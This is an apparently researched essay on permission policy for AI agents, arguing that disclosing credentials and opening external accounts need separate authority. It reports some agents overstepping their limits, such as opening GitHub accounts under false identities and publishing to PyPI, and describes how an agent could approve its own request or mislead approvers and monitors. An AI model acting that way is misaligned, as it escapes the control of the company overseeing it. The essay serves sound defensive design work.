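The first premise is close to the legal rule on incidental steps, and the second follows from what a technician can do with a key and what a supplier can do with an account. Zhou and Zhang express the fourth in symbols, where A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires and G is the set in the current grant. The agent may follow the plan only if A(π) ⊆ G, meaning the grant already contains every permission the plan requires. Switching plans changes A(π) but not G. If no adequate plan fits within the grant, they would have the system propose a specific expansion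 of the grant, negotiate a reduced result or ask for clarification.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is partly a claim about what managers expect, so it will be true in some companies and false in others. People can expect a type of step without foreseeing the particular one. For example, anyone who asks for a customer survey expects emails to customers. It is much less clear that they expect the agent to use a new supplier, and few would expect it to give a stranger the database key.

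When the agent can't tell whether its permission covers a step, it should consider which mistake would be worse. If it wrongly assumes it lacks permission, the manager has to answer a message and perhaps wait a day. But if it wrongly assumes it has permission, someone may copy the company's customer list, and revoking access afterward won't get the copy back.

The law already requires specific consent for some acts by human agents. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), someone with a power of attorney can make a gift, change a beneficiary or delegate their authority only with an express grant or a court order. Of these, delegation is the closest to emailing a bearer credential. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes a similar rule for acts that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. The principal must consent to the specific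 act, or to a type of act that they could reasonably expect. This rule is only an analogy, because an overeager agent isn't disloyal.

The third premise doesn't matter if the manager had no right to permit the step, as with a purchase that only the procurement department can make.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The company gave the agent access to the database key, but this doesn't imply that the agent may use the key as it sees fit. A story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows why.

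Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory, where they kept the statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

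The compiler had the customer's authority for the debugging notes and the engineers' authority for the statistics. It had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using, so it used the engineers' authority to carry out the customer's request.

The operations agent is in a similar position. It has the database key to look up customers and a mailbox to write to people. When the support desk asks for the key, the agent can email it. Both permissions are genuine, but the company didn't grant either one to give outsiders access to its database.

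*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, concludes that having a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action. A security system also has to establish which agent acted, what the user delegated to it and which part of that delegation covered the action.

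Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that identify a resource and permit its use. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging notes. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't have the compiler write to it. Capabilities prevent this mix-up, but an agent that can pass on a capability for the customer database could still give it to the technician. Someone has to decide separately whether the agent may do that.

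### Ordinary means and everyday employees

Delegation would be useless if it covered only the steps a person listed. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent who must drive a package across the country and may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. The principal would not want to be called about each purchase. Opening an account with a survey service could likewise be covered by permission for the task in this case.

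The same text also describes a limit on an agent's authority. An agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books can sign a contract for the books, but has no authority to accept a seller's clause that sends the buyer's unrelated claims about childhood bullying to private arbitration.

The California Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (Jenkins, 2024). Charles Logan had given his nephew, Mark Harrod, power to make health care decisions for him. When Logan broke a leg, Harrod signed two contracts with a nursing facility, one for admission and an optional one that gave up the right to take disputes to court. Logan later sued over his care. The court unanimously held that the second contract was outside Harrod's authority, because he could get his uncle admitted without it and courts don't infer powers that an agent doesn't need to do the job.

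By that test, the operations agent had no implied authority for either step, because the company already paid for a survey tool and the agent could have asked for its own login. The reply is much weaker when there is no other way to do the task. If the company had no survey tool and the manager had written "find something and send it", the manager would have expected a new account, and the third premise would be false. A task that requires emailing a key to a support desk is harder to imagine, since the vendor's staff can normally use their own accounts.

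In many companies, employees sign up for software without asking and nobody minds, so it may be unclear why an agent should need separate permission. One answer is that an employee is usually still there to explain the charge to the finance department when the renewal notice arrives, whereas the operations agent's session ends on Friday. But the company could fix this by naming an owner for each account and requiring sign-ups to use an email address on its own domain.

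A company's tolerance of sign-ups is also good evidence of what its managers expect. If any employee may spend $50 a month on software without asking, it would be odd to forbid the company's agent to do the same. The company should write down the permission and its limits, because an agent can't learn office customs by watching colleagues. The comparison with employees gives less support for letting an agent disclose credentials, because a company that tolerates sign-ups may still object strongly when an employee sends a supplier the customer database key.

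### Emails, purchases and installed software

An agent can't unsend an email, a purchase commits the company's money, and an installed program can keep running after the agent has finished. If every lasting effect required separate authority, an agent would need it for much of its ordinary work.

The second premise is narrower because it concerns only powers and obligations. Most emails give the recipient information but no power to act as the company. When the agent buys a box of printer paper, the obligation ends with delivery and payment. The company's administrators control an ordinary program on its own computers and can remove it. But the technician with the key can act as the company, and the survey service can keep charging the company's card.

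Some other actions create the same kinds of power or obligation. An agent might sign a one-year lease, give an outsider access to a shared folder, or install software that lets a contractor control the company's computers. The argument for keys and accounts applies equally to these. *Authorization Architectures* goes further and recommends renewed approval for all external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments.

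The argument therefore covers more than credential disclosure and account creation. These two are a sensible place to start because a company that watches only for deletions and payments could miss them. Neither deletes a file or necessarily moves money at the time. Michigan's legislature also settled for a list of particular acts, which leaves out many others with lasting effects.

### Good judgement and the cost of stopping

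An agent that reliably understood what its manager wanted might not need a rule. DeMott writes that human agents have to interpret instructions in the way they reasonably believe the principal would want at the time they act. A list of forbidden steps can't replace the judgement this requires.

Current models don't have reliable judgement of this kind, as Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's simulations showed. *Authorization Architectures* makes the more general point that developers train agents on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and that an agent can learn to satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. The review therefore treats the model's judgement as a first filter to reduce bad proposals, and leaves the decision to controls outside the model. Shkolnikov likewise argues that the adaptive part of an agent must not be able to enlarge its permissions or create credentials.

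This part of the reply will weaken as models improve. But even if an agent could predict perfectly what a manager would say, the manager still wouldn't have a power that belongs to the procurement department. The agent may also lack relevant facts, such as the legal team's rejection of the same supplier last year. An agent with good judgement would recognise both problems and ask. If the manager does have the power and the agent knows everything relevant, the rule is unnecessary and slows down a good agent. That delay is worth accepting for as long as a company can't tell in advance which of its agents are that good.

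Asking the manager first can delay the task, and people delegate work largely so that they don't have to supervise it. If the agent reaches the sign-up page at 11 p.m. on Thursday, the manager may be asleep, and there may be no survey on Friday.

However, someone entitled to give separate authority can do so in advance. DeMott describes a principal's consent to an agent's transactions as given beforehand and remaining in the background while the agent negotiates. For example, a company could decide in January that its agent may open survey accounts costing up to $50 a month. Zhou and Zhang write that several tool calls can carry out one approved decision, so the agent needn't ask again at each stage of a sign-up.

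This works only for needs that the company foresees, and agents are useful partly because they can handle tasks that nobody foresaw. Some agents will have to wait and will miss deadlines. The objection is strongest for an agent that regularly sets up new software services. Its company would have to set generous limits, or people might get so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

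### Fixed classes or risk scores

A rule for credential disclosure treats a key to a weather service the same way as a key to a bank's secrets. An alternative is to estimate the risk of each action and stop only the dangerous ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes a system that permits an action if and only if the action's risk score is below a limit set by how far the system currently trusts the agent. Operations on secrets and personal data score high, while operations that are read-only or confined to one user's session score low.

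Scores can distinguish actions that a class groups together, such as buying one $50 plan and buying 10,000 licences. They can also flag a dangerous action that no class covers, such as giving an outsider access to a shared folder. A policy that uses only fixed classes loses both advantages.

But a risk score doesn't determine who may approve an action. The expected loss from a $50 survey plan is tiny, but buying it may still be the procurement department's decision, however trusted the agent is. *SoK*'s low score for read-only operations also fits credentials poorly, since an agent that has read a key into its context can disclose it in one email.

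*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tests automated judges that review records of what agents did. Under its scoring instructions, the judges assess separately whether the agent stayed within the user's request and whether it did anything unsafe. On the overall five-point scale, however, a 4 can mean either unauthorised behaviour or unsafe behaviour that carries a material risk. Someone who sees only the 4 can't tell whether the agent needed permission or should not have acted at all.

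Scoring is also error-prone. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions, using the older model GPT-4o. The paper's own method missed 3.9% of the risky cases but wrongly flagged 36.7% of the harmless ones. A newer model might well do better.

Fixed rules also performed poorly in this comparison. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, wrongly flagged 37.3% of the harmless cases and missed 46.5% of the risky ones. The benchmark doesn't test whether a system can recognise a sign-up or a disclosed key, so it can't show how well rules for these two classes of action would work. With a rule that covers a whole class, software doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm, but it still has to recognise that a web form opens an account.

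Risk can also depend on the order of events. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether its effects are reversible, whether outsiders can observe them and whether it transfers value. The paper acknowledges that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination, which its ratings don't capture. For example, fetching a key and sending an email are both routine, but after fetching the key, the agent can disclose it in the email. A class of actions defined by its effect, such as a new recipient holding a credential, at least covers this combination.

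Fixed checks and risk scores work better together. *Authorization Architectures* would use fixed checks for non-negotiable limits, and a score to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs further approval or extra logging. *Capability Minimization* also combines them, since its planner prefers low-risk tools but must still get authorisation for high-risk ones. For keys and accounts, the class of action should determine whether the agent needs separate authority, and the score can help decide how closely someone examines the request.

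### When separate authority is unnecessary

Some actions look like credential disclosure or account creation but create no power or obligation worth guarding. Suppose the agent sends an outside contractor a token that expires after 15 minutes and can only read invented customer records. The contractor gains almost nothing, so asking permission would waste time. If the token could also create permanent keys, its short lifetime wouldn't be enough reason to skip asking.

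An account in a closed test system is similar. A developer may ask an agent to test the company's sign-up page by registering 200 imaginary customers on a private copy of the website. No outside service gains a customer, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. But somebody other than the agent must confirm that the system is closed, because an agent can be wrong about this, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it published to PyPI.

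Cloudflare's temporary accounts are a borderline case because they involve no payment and last an hour unless somebody claims them. A company could reasonably let its agents open them without separate permission to try out harmless code. It should not allow this for programs that contain customer data, since an hour is long enough for someone to copy the data.

The agent needs no further permission when the assigned task is to create an account or disclose a credential. If the procurement department tells the agent to open an account with a named survey service on the $50 plan, the department has already given separate authority, and asking again would only annoy people. That authority covers only that account. If the service then prompts the agent for the database key to import the customer list, the agent has to ask someone with authority over the database.

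## How could the two action classes be defined in a permission policy?

A company that wants its agent to have separate authority for disclosing credentials and creating accounts needs rules that software can use to pick out these few actions from thousands of ordinary emails and web forms. The company can start from the rules that makers of browser agents already publish for passwords and new accounts.

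### Current product rules

Browser and computer-use agents look at a screen and click or type much as a person would. They can reach almost any login page or sign-up form, so their makers have had to decide what the agents may do there.

OpenAI advises developers who use its computer-use tool to sort risky actions into three levels. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it changes persistent access, such as API keys, or submits anything to a third party on the user's behalf. For some other steps, such as logging in to a site the user asked it to visit, permission in the original prompt is enough. OpenAI counts typing a password, one-time code or API key into a form as transmitting it, so the agent has to ask before typing, not just before pressing "Submit".

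OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a consumer product in which the user types the password into a secure form hidden from the model. The login stays active for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI launched this browser with no way to log in, so rules like these can change as a product develops.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from creating accounts, whatever permissions the user has given. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists account creation and acceptance of terms as steps that Gemini may ask the user to take over. Google also gives developers who build their own agents on Gemini a set of safety categories, including `ACCOUNT_CREATION` and `LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS`, and lets them switch some off.

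| Product | Passwords and keys | Logging in | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use tool (advice to developers) | Ask before typing one, unless the user has approved that specific use | Allow if the user's prompt permits it | No rule by name, but ask before submitting anything to a third party |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | The user types them into a form that the model can't see | The user logs in and the session stays open | Ask before making an account commitment |
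| Claude in Chrome | Ask before entering sensitive information | A password manager can fill in the login | Forbid |
| Gemini in Chrome | The password manager doesn't share them with Gemini | Ask before the password manager logs in | May hand over to the user |
| Gemini API (categories and sample instructions) | Ask before using saved passwords | Ask | Restrict through a named category |

Anthropic and Google treat account creation as a separate category. Neither they nor OpenAI have a separate category for credential disclosure, which all three cover through broader rules on sensitive data or on sending messages. These rules can overlap. Under OpenAI's advice, emailing an API key counts both as sending something to a third party, which always requires a fresh confirmation, and as transmitting sensitive data, for which earlier approval can be enough. The stricter rule should presumably apply.

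The word "forbidden" also needs a consistent meaning. Google's sample instructions tell the agent that it is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service, but also to ask the user and proceed if the user agrees. On another support page, Anthropic lists entering sensitive data as prohibited for Claude, but the permissions guide allows it with explicit permission. A company's policy should use "forbidden" only for actions that nobody can approve during the task.

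All these rules depend on the user being the right person to ask, which is reasonable when somebody is booking their own holiday. But the manager who wants a survey isn't authorized to buy software, so a company's policy also has to specify who can approve each action.

### Why tool names and keywords are not enough

A policy can easily refer to tools by name, because every tool call includes the tool's name. But the operations agent would use the same email tool to send the survey as to send the database key, so a rule that blocks or allows the tool would apply to both emails.

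Google's category for communication tools restricts an agent from sending emails and chat messages on its own, so it restricts emailing a key only by restricting all other emails too. The agent could still paste a key into a web form, unless another category covers the form.

Tool names are even less informative when the tools are general-purpose. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a single tool that runs whatever code the model writes. A call that runs a script to log in to a website and submit a form has the same tool name as a call that only reads the page. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the software that runs the script.

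Rules about commands can be too broad in the same way. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that Claude Code, in its manual mode, asks before running `curl`, a program that exchanges data with web servers. A user who tires of these requests can add a rule that allows every use of `curl`. Even if the user only wants the agent to read web pages, the rule would also allow some sign-ups and disclosures, because `curl` can submit forms and send files.

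Keywords can help software spot actions that need a closer look, but they can't define either class. An email reminding staff to change their passwords contains the word "password" but no credential, while an API key may be a string of random characters with no obvious label. A sign-up button may read "Get started".

Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use better evidence. ToolFence checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from, and AC4A maps an application's operations to the permissions they require. Software with such information could detect that a random-looking string in an email came from the vault.

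### Credential disclosure as an effect

Credential disclosure is already defined by its effect, which is that a recipient with no prior right to a working credential can obtain it. The definition therefore covers emails, shared files and web forms equally. The company doesn't have to prove that the recipient read the credential, which it could rarely do.

We can define disclosure with a test much like Zhou and Zhang's test for plans. Let R(a) be the set of credential–recipient pairs that an action *a* makes available. Let E be the set of pairs that someone with authority over the credential had allowed beforehand. The action is a disclosure if R(a) ⊈ E, meaning that it makes available at least one pair that nobody with that authority had allowed.

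A policy has to consider four variables:

| Variable | What the company needs to know | If the agent emails the database key to the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Power | What can the holder do, including creating other credentials? | Export and delete customer records |
| Lifetime | When will it stop working, and could anything created with it last longer? | It works until somebody revokes it |
| Recipient | Who will be able to obtain it? | Everyone who can read the support inbox |
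| Prior entitlement | Had someone with authority over it already allowed this recipient to hold it, and for what purpose? | No |

Whether an action is a disclosure depends on who receives the credential and whether they were already entitled to it. The company should decide how strictly to treat the action based on what the credential allows and how long it stays valid.

Entitlement is the hardest variable to establish, since few companies have a complete list of who may hold each credential. A company could start with a default rule that the issuing service may receive a credential through its own login page or API, and that the employee or program to which the company assigned the credential may hold it. Anyone else needs an entry in E. A request for the key on a supplier's web form doesn't create that entry, just as text on a screen doesn't count as permission under OpenAI's guidance.

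### External account creation as an effect

External account creation is also defined by its effect. An action belongs to this class if it registers a new account that is attributable to the company or places obligations on it, whether the agent fills in a form, runs a command or presses a "Sign in with Google" button.

This definition is hard to apply when an agent invents a name. In AISI's tests, an agent opened GitHub accounts under false identities, and GitHub had no obvious way to attribute those accounts to AISI. A free account may also carry few obligations. The company should therefore treat any account its agent opens while working for it as attributable to the company, whatever name the agent gives.

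Suppose that in January the procurement department pre-approves a range of survey accounts. On Wednesday, the operations agent finds a plan that nearly fits:

| Variable | Pre-approved range | Wednesday's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Any of three named survey companies | One of the three |
| Name | The company's legal name | The company's legal name |
| Terms | Standard terms, with the right to cancel every month | Standard terms, with a one-year commitment |
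| Cost | Up to $50 a month | $50 a month |
| Data | Names and email addresses of customers who accept surveys | The same |
| Recovery | A company mailbox that two employees can open | The same |

The plan is outside the range because of its one-year commitment. If procurement had limited only the monthly price, the agent could have committed the company to $600 without asking. The range also needs a limit on the number of accounts, or the agent could open ten at $50 a month each.

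### A decision procedure

Software can apply both definitions in the same five steps:

1. **Identify the effects.** Include the effects of earlier steps and of work passed to other agents. If the action neither discloses a credential nor creates an external account, leave it to the company's other rules.
2. **Check the prohibitions.** If the company forbids the action, return *forbid*.
3. **Check the facts.** If the software can't establish one of the variables, such as the recipient or the cost, return *ask*.
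4. **Look for existing authority.** If an entitled person has approved this particular action, or every variable is within a pre-approved range, return *allow*.
5. **Otherwise, return *ask*.** Send the request to someone entitled to approve it.

The prohibitions will vary between companies. The survey company's would-be customer might forbid its agent from telling anyone a one-time code, or from giving outsiders any credential that can alter customer records or create new credentials. It might also forbid the agent from opening an account under an invented name or with a recovery address the company doesn't control.

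The procedure checks prohibitions before approvals so that a manager in a hurry can't make an exception, though whoever is responsible for the policy can still change it. When facts are missing, the agent asks a person, because the agent may be the only one who knows they are missing and the person may be able to supply them.

A pre-approved range requires every variable to be within its limit, whereas a risk score might let a low price make up for a long commitment. This makes the result easier to predict, but the agent will sometimes have to ask about a plan that everyone would consider harmless, such as one that costs $51.

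One approval can cover several steps. OpenAI advises developers to group imminent, well-defined risky actions into a single request, but not to include unclear future steps. Procurement could therefore approve the company details, the terms and the payment together once the agent has found the plan, but should not approve in advance whatever data the service might request after the account exists.

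### A grant in OAuth's structured format

The company then has to express the range in a form that software can compare with a request. OAuth originally described permissions with short strings called scopes. A scope such as `calendar.read` may be enough for reading a calendar, but it has no separate fields for a supplier, a price or a recovery address.

OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension also known as RFC 9396, allows a program to describe the permission it wants in a structured object. A grant for one survey account might look like this:

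```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "external_account_creation",
      "locations": ["urn:example:account-desk"],
      "actions": ["create"],
      "datatypes": ["customer_name", "customer_email"],
      "privileges": ["run_surveys"],
      "provider": "Example Surveys",
      "account_holder": "Example Company Ltd",
      "terms": "standard-monthly-2026-11",
      "max_monthly_cost": {"amount": "50.00", "currency": "USD"},
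      "max_accounts": 1,
      "recovery_owner": "marketing-operations"
    }
  ]
}
```

The outer name, `authorization_details`, introduces a list, so one request can include several grants. The fields inside this grant have the following meanings:

| Field | Meaning in this grant |
|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of permission, which determines the other fields that may appear |
| `locations` | Where the agent can use the grant, in this case a program that opens accounts for the company |
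| `actions` | What the agent may have that program do |
| `datatypes` | The kinds of data the permission covers |
| `privileges` | The level of access the agent will have, which excludes billing |
| `provider` | The service with which the program may open an account |
| `account_holder` | The name on the account |
| `terms` | The version of the terms that the company has accepted |
| `max_monthly_cost` | The highest monthly price |
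| `max_accounts` | The number of accounts the program may open |
| `recovery_owner` | The team whose mailbox will receive password resets |

RFC 9396 defines the first five of these fields and requires only `type`. It also defines `identifier`, which names a particular existing resource, but this grant omits that field because the account doesn't exist yet. The company would have to define the remaining fields and the rules for this type of grant.

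The agent's software sends the object to an authorisation server, the program that issues access tokens. If procurement approves the request, or has already approved the range, the server issues a token with those details. The server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise or an object that breaks the rules for its type. A misspelled `max_monthly_cost` should therefore produce an error rather than a grant with no price limit.

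The standard fields can also combine to permit more than a policy's author intended. An object permits every listed action at every listed location for every listed kind of data, so one that lists two locations and two kinds of data covers all four combinations. A company that wants to permit only two of them needs two separate objects.

The company could also define a type of structured grant for disclosures, with fields for the credential, the recipient, the purpose and the expiry time. The grant should refer to the credential by a name such as "survey repair token", since including the secret itself would disclose it to everything that reads the grant.

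### The execution grant

A structured grant may leave some details for the agent to choose, and RFC 9396 doesn't require a token to stop working after one use. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement that ties authority to a single concrete operation.

Their process starts with a structured version of the user's request, which they call the intent object. The agent then proposes one complete action, including its target and all its details. A separate program decides whether to allow it. In simplified notation, it may allow an action *x* under an intent *I* only if:

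**Within(I, x) ∧ Root(x) ∧ Operational(x) ∧ Evidence(x)**

The action must stay within the limits of the intent. It must also satisfy the *root policy*, which contains rules that nobody can override during the decision, and the *operational policy*, which can add restrictions but can't remove those in the root policy. All required evidence, such as procurement's approval, must be valid. Missing, expired, conflicting or unknown evidence leads to a refusal. The prohibitions in the decision procedure would fit well in the root policy.

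If the program allows the action, it records the decision and its conditions in a document that does not itself authorize the agent to act. A separate step issues the *execution grant*, which gives the agent that authority. The agent can use the grant once, for exactly that action, and only if the conditions still hold at that time. The grant becomes permanently unusable once the agent uses it, it expires, or someone revokes it.

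If procurement approves a plan at $50 a month and the price rises to $60 before the agent reaches the payment page, the grant doesn't cover the purchase, because it is now a different action. Similarly, a grant to send a repair token to one technician doesn't authorise the agent to send it to another. The scheme would also refuse the original purchase if the company had changed its purchasing policy since the approval, even if the new policy still allowed the plan, and the software would have to decide again.

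Pre-approved ranges are still possible. Wu and colleagues do not let one grant cover several alternative actions, but the intent can leave choices open until the agent proposes an exact action. January's range could therefore be part of the intent or the policy, and software could issue a separate grant for each account that fits, so procurement wouldn't have to answer a new request every time.

Sign-up websites may be a poor match for the scheme. Wu and colleagues require the final check, the spending of the grant and the protected effect to happen as one indivisible operation. A company can arrange this in its own database, but it usually can't extend it to an outside website. If the connection fails after the agent presses "Create account", the company may not know whether the account exists. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, which here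 could create two accounts.

Wu and colleagues tested a small version of their design for financial transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks produced the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. These results are good evidence that the rules are precise enough to program, but the tests did not involve keys, accounts or a real company's systems. The design also can't establish that the intent object matches what the manager meant, or that the agent has no other way to perform the action.

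### Applying the procedure to the survey

The operations agent's first option is to take the administrator's password from the vault and log in to the existing survey tool. The survey company already receives that password at login, and logging in creates no new account, so the action belongs to neither class. Whether the agent may do this depends on its own company's other rules, which reserve the password for the IT department.

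Emailing the database key to the support desk is a disclosure. The key can delete customer records, so the procedure returns *forbid*. The agent could instead propose a token that can only read survey settings and expires after an hour. The company's list of prohibitions doesn't cover that token, so the procedure would return *ask*, and someone with authority over the database could approve it.

The one-year survey plan is outside the pre-approved range, so the agent has to ask procurement. If the same service offers a monthly plan that meets all the other limits, the procedure returns *allow*. The agent could then open the account at 11 p.m. on Thursday without waiting for approval.

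### Hard cases

The following results use the same prohibitions and range of survey accounts. Actions marked "Neither" are in neither class, so the company's other rules apply.

| Action | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a password into the login page of the service that issued it | Neither | Other rules apply |
| Typing the password into a page with an unfamiliar address | Possible disclosure | Ask, because the recipient is uncertain |
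| Storing a key in the company's build system | Disclosure if it gives the key to anyone not entitled to hold it | Ask in that case |
| Reading a one-time code to a caller who claims to work for the bank | Disclosure | Forbid |
| Accepting an invitation to a customer's online workspace | Account creation if the agent needs a new account | Ask |
| Pressing "Sign in with ChatGPT" on a new website | Account creation if the website registers an account | Ask |
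| Approving another application's request to read the company calendar | Disclosure, because the application receives a new token | Ask |
| Sending a contractor a private link that opens without a login | Disclosure | Ask |
| Passing a key to a helper agent run by another firm | Disclosure unless that firm may already hold the key | Ask, or forbid if the key is too powerful |
| Saving the database key in a folder that another agent then shares with a contractor | Disclosure when the second agent shares the folder | Forbid |
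| Taking a screenshot of a page that displays a key, when an outside provider runs the model | Disclosure unless the provider may hold the key | Ask, or forbid if the key is too powerful |
| Opening a temporary Cloudflare account to test harmless code | Account creation | Ask, unless a separate range covers it |

Login pages are a hard case because a fake page can look identical to a real one. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a separate model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees the form. A password manager that recognises website addresses can provide similar protection. Both safeguards help establish who the recipient is without changing the definition.

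A build system tests and publishes a company's software, and it often needs keys to do so. If an administrator has already allowed the system to hold a particular key, an agent that stores the key there is not disclosing it. Storing the key is a disclosure if the agent puts it in a setting that every developer can read, or if an outside contractor administers the system. The agent therefore needs to know who can read the storage location, and it may not be able to tell from the location's name.

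A short lifetime doesn't always make a one-time code safe to disclose. A caller can use the code to log in within seconds, and the resulting session may last much longer than the code. But an agent that types the code into the website that sent it is only completing a login.

When the customer invites the operations agent to a workspace, the agent would still have to accept the provider's terms in its own company's name, even though the customer chose the workspace and may be paying for it. If the company already has an account with that provider, accepting the invitation may only add the workspace to that account. The action would then be neither credential disclosure nor account creation, but it could still commit the company to sharing documents with the customer.

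Sign-in buttons illustrate the difference between the two classes, because using one may open an account without disclosing a credential. When someone uses a ChatGPT account only to prove who they are, OpenAI gives the other application their name, email address and any profile picture, but not their tokens. If the application also asks for access to the user's data, the agent needs authority to grant that too.

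In the shared-folder case, the first agent copies a key to a folder that only employees can open, and the second shares that folder in response to an ordinary request. Neither agent seems to have done much individually, but the second discloses the key by sharing the folder. The software therefore has to apply the definition to the folder's actual contents and new readers. Dividing the work between agents doesn't create new permission to send the key.

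Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that records earlier events in a session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the restrictions being adequate and on the system deciding on actions one at a time. More generally, a monitor can connect two steps only if it observes both. If the two agents belong to different departments with separate logs, both departments may miss the disclosure.

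Computer-use software routinely sends screenshots to the model so that it can choose its next click. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider receives any key in a screenshot before the model can recognise the key and request permission. The procedure therefore gives the right answer only if other software examines the screenshot before the computer-use software sends it. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of screenshots.

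### Where the definitions catch too much or too little

Many websites register an account for anyone who subscribes to a newsletter, joins an online seminar or buys office supplies. The definition covers these accounts if they are attributable to the company. If the agent had to ask each time, the procurement department would receive many requests about newsletters. The company could pre-approve free accounts that involve no continuing commitment and for which the agent provides only a work email address. OpenAI's own guidance is stricter and requires confirmation before an agent subscribes to notifications.

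The definition of disclosure also covers some trivial credentials, such as a private link to a brochure that anyone can get from the company's website. Ranges can handle these cases if the software can determine what the credential opens.

Other actions fall into neither class but give outsiders comparable powers. The agent can add a contractor's existing account to a shared folder, which gives the contractor access but discloses no credential. It can raise the company's order with an existing supplier from one licence to 10,000 without opening an account. It can also create an API key in an account the company already has. The key isn't disclosed while only the agent holds it, but it may keep working after the agent's task ends.

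The product rules cover some of these gaps. OpenAI requires confirmation before an agent changes account permissions, sharing settings or persistent access. Claude in Chrome needs explicit permission to modify permission settings or grant authorisations. A company could add one class for changes to access and another for new commitments under existing accounts. That would be clearer than treating a larger software order as account creation. The company could also ask more useful questions about each action, such as which files the contractor can open in a shared folder, or how many licences it will have to pay for in a software order.

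Neither definition covers disclosing the data that a credential protects. If the agent emails the entire customer list to the contractor, it discloses no credential and opens no account, but the contractor can now read the list without the database key.

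## Who should approve these actions, and does asking for approval work?

If the operations agent has to ask before it buys the one-year survey plan, the manager is the easiest person to ask, because they know what the survey is for and will probably answer quickly. But the manager has no power to buy software, so clicking "Allow" would not authorise the purchase.

### Who is entitled to say yes

The software that runs an agent usually sends permission requests to the agent's user. In a company, the right approver depends on what the action would give away or commit the company to.

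| What the agent wants to do | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Give the support desk a token for the customer database | The person responsible for the database |
| Commit the company to a paid plan | The procurement department, or a budget holder with power to buy software |
| Accept unusual terms | Whoever may sign contracts of that kind, often after legal advice |
| Upload the customer list to a new supplier | The person responsible for customer data |

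The owner of a credential, for this purpose, is the person responsible for what it gives access to. Being able to open the vault doesn't entitle an IT administrator to send the database key to a supplier. Even the person responsible for the database may need the vendor's agreement first, if the vendor's terms forbid sharing keys. When a key opens the systems of several departments, no department head can approve its disclosure on behalf of the others, so a security team is a better choice.

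Signing up for one survey plan could require three of these approvals. The company can avoid three separate requests by giving one person authority over all of them up to a limit. In a firm of four people, the owner probably has all the authority already, so one request is enough.

The right approver may also be busy when the agent needs an answer. South describes an agent that spends weeks arranging a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, then encounters a signing bonus above the company's limit. Under a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the agent can send a request to someone authorized to approve the bonus, who answers on their own device. Meanwhile, the agent continues with the rest of the work.

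### Separation of privilege and separation of duty

Some actions should need approval from more than one person. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call this principle *separation of privilege*, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles*. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Banks use this arrangement for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons.

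*Separation of duty* applies a similar idea to a whole process. David Clark and David Wilson described it in a 1987 paper on commercial security. One employee might order goods, another record their arrival and a third pay the invoice. According to *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge teaching text, they reasoned that most businesses care more about keeping records accurate than keeping them secret, and can check a stock list by counting the stock. For new accounts, a company could have procurement approve each sign-up and the finance department compare the card statement with the list of approved accounts. This monthly check would reveal any paid account that an agent opened without asking, but would miss free ones.

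The company could require two approvals for a token that can change customer records and only one for a token that reads survey settings. But two approvals protect the company only to the extent that they are independent of each other and of the agent. If both approvers rely on a summary the agent wrote, they will both be misled if it is false. And if the company emails approval links to a mailbox that the agent can open, the agent can approve its own request.

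### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. They evidently read the plans, though they may have been correcting them rather than worrying about safety.

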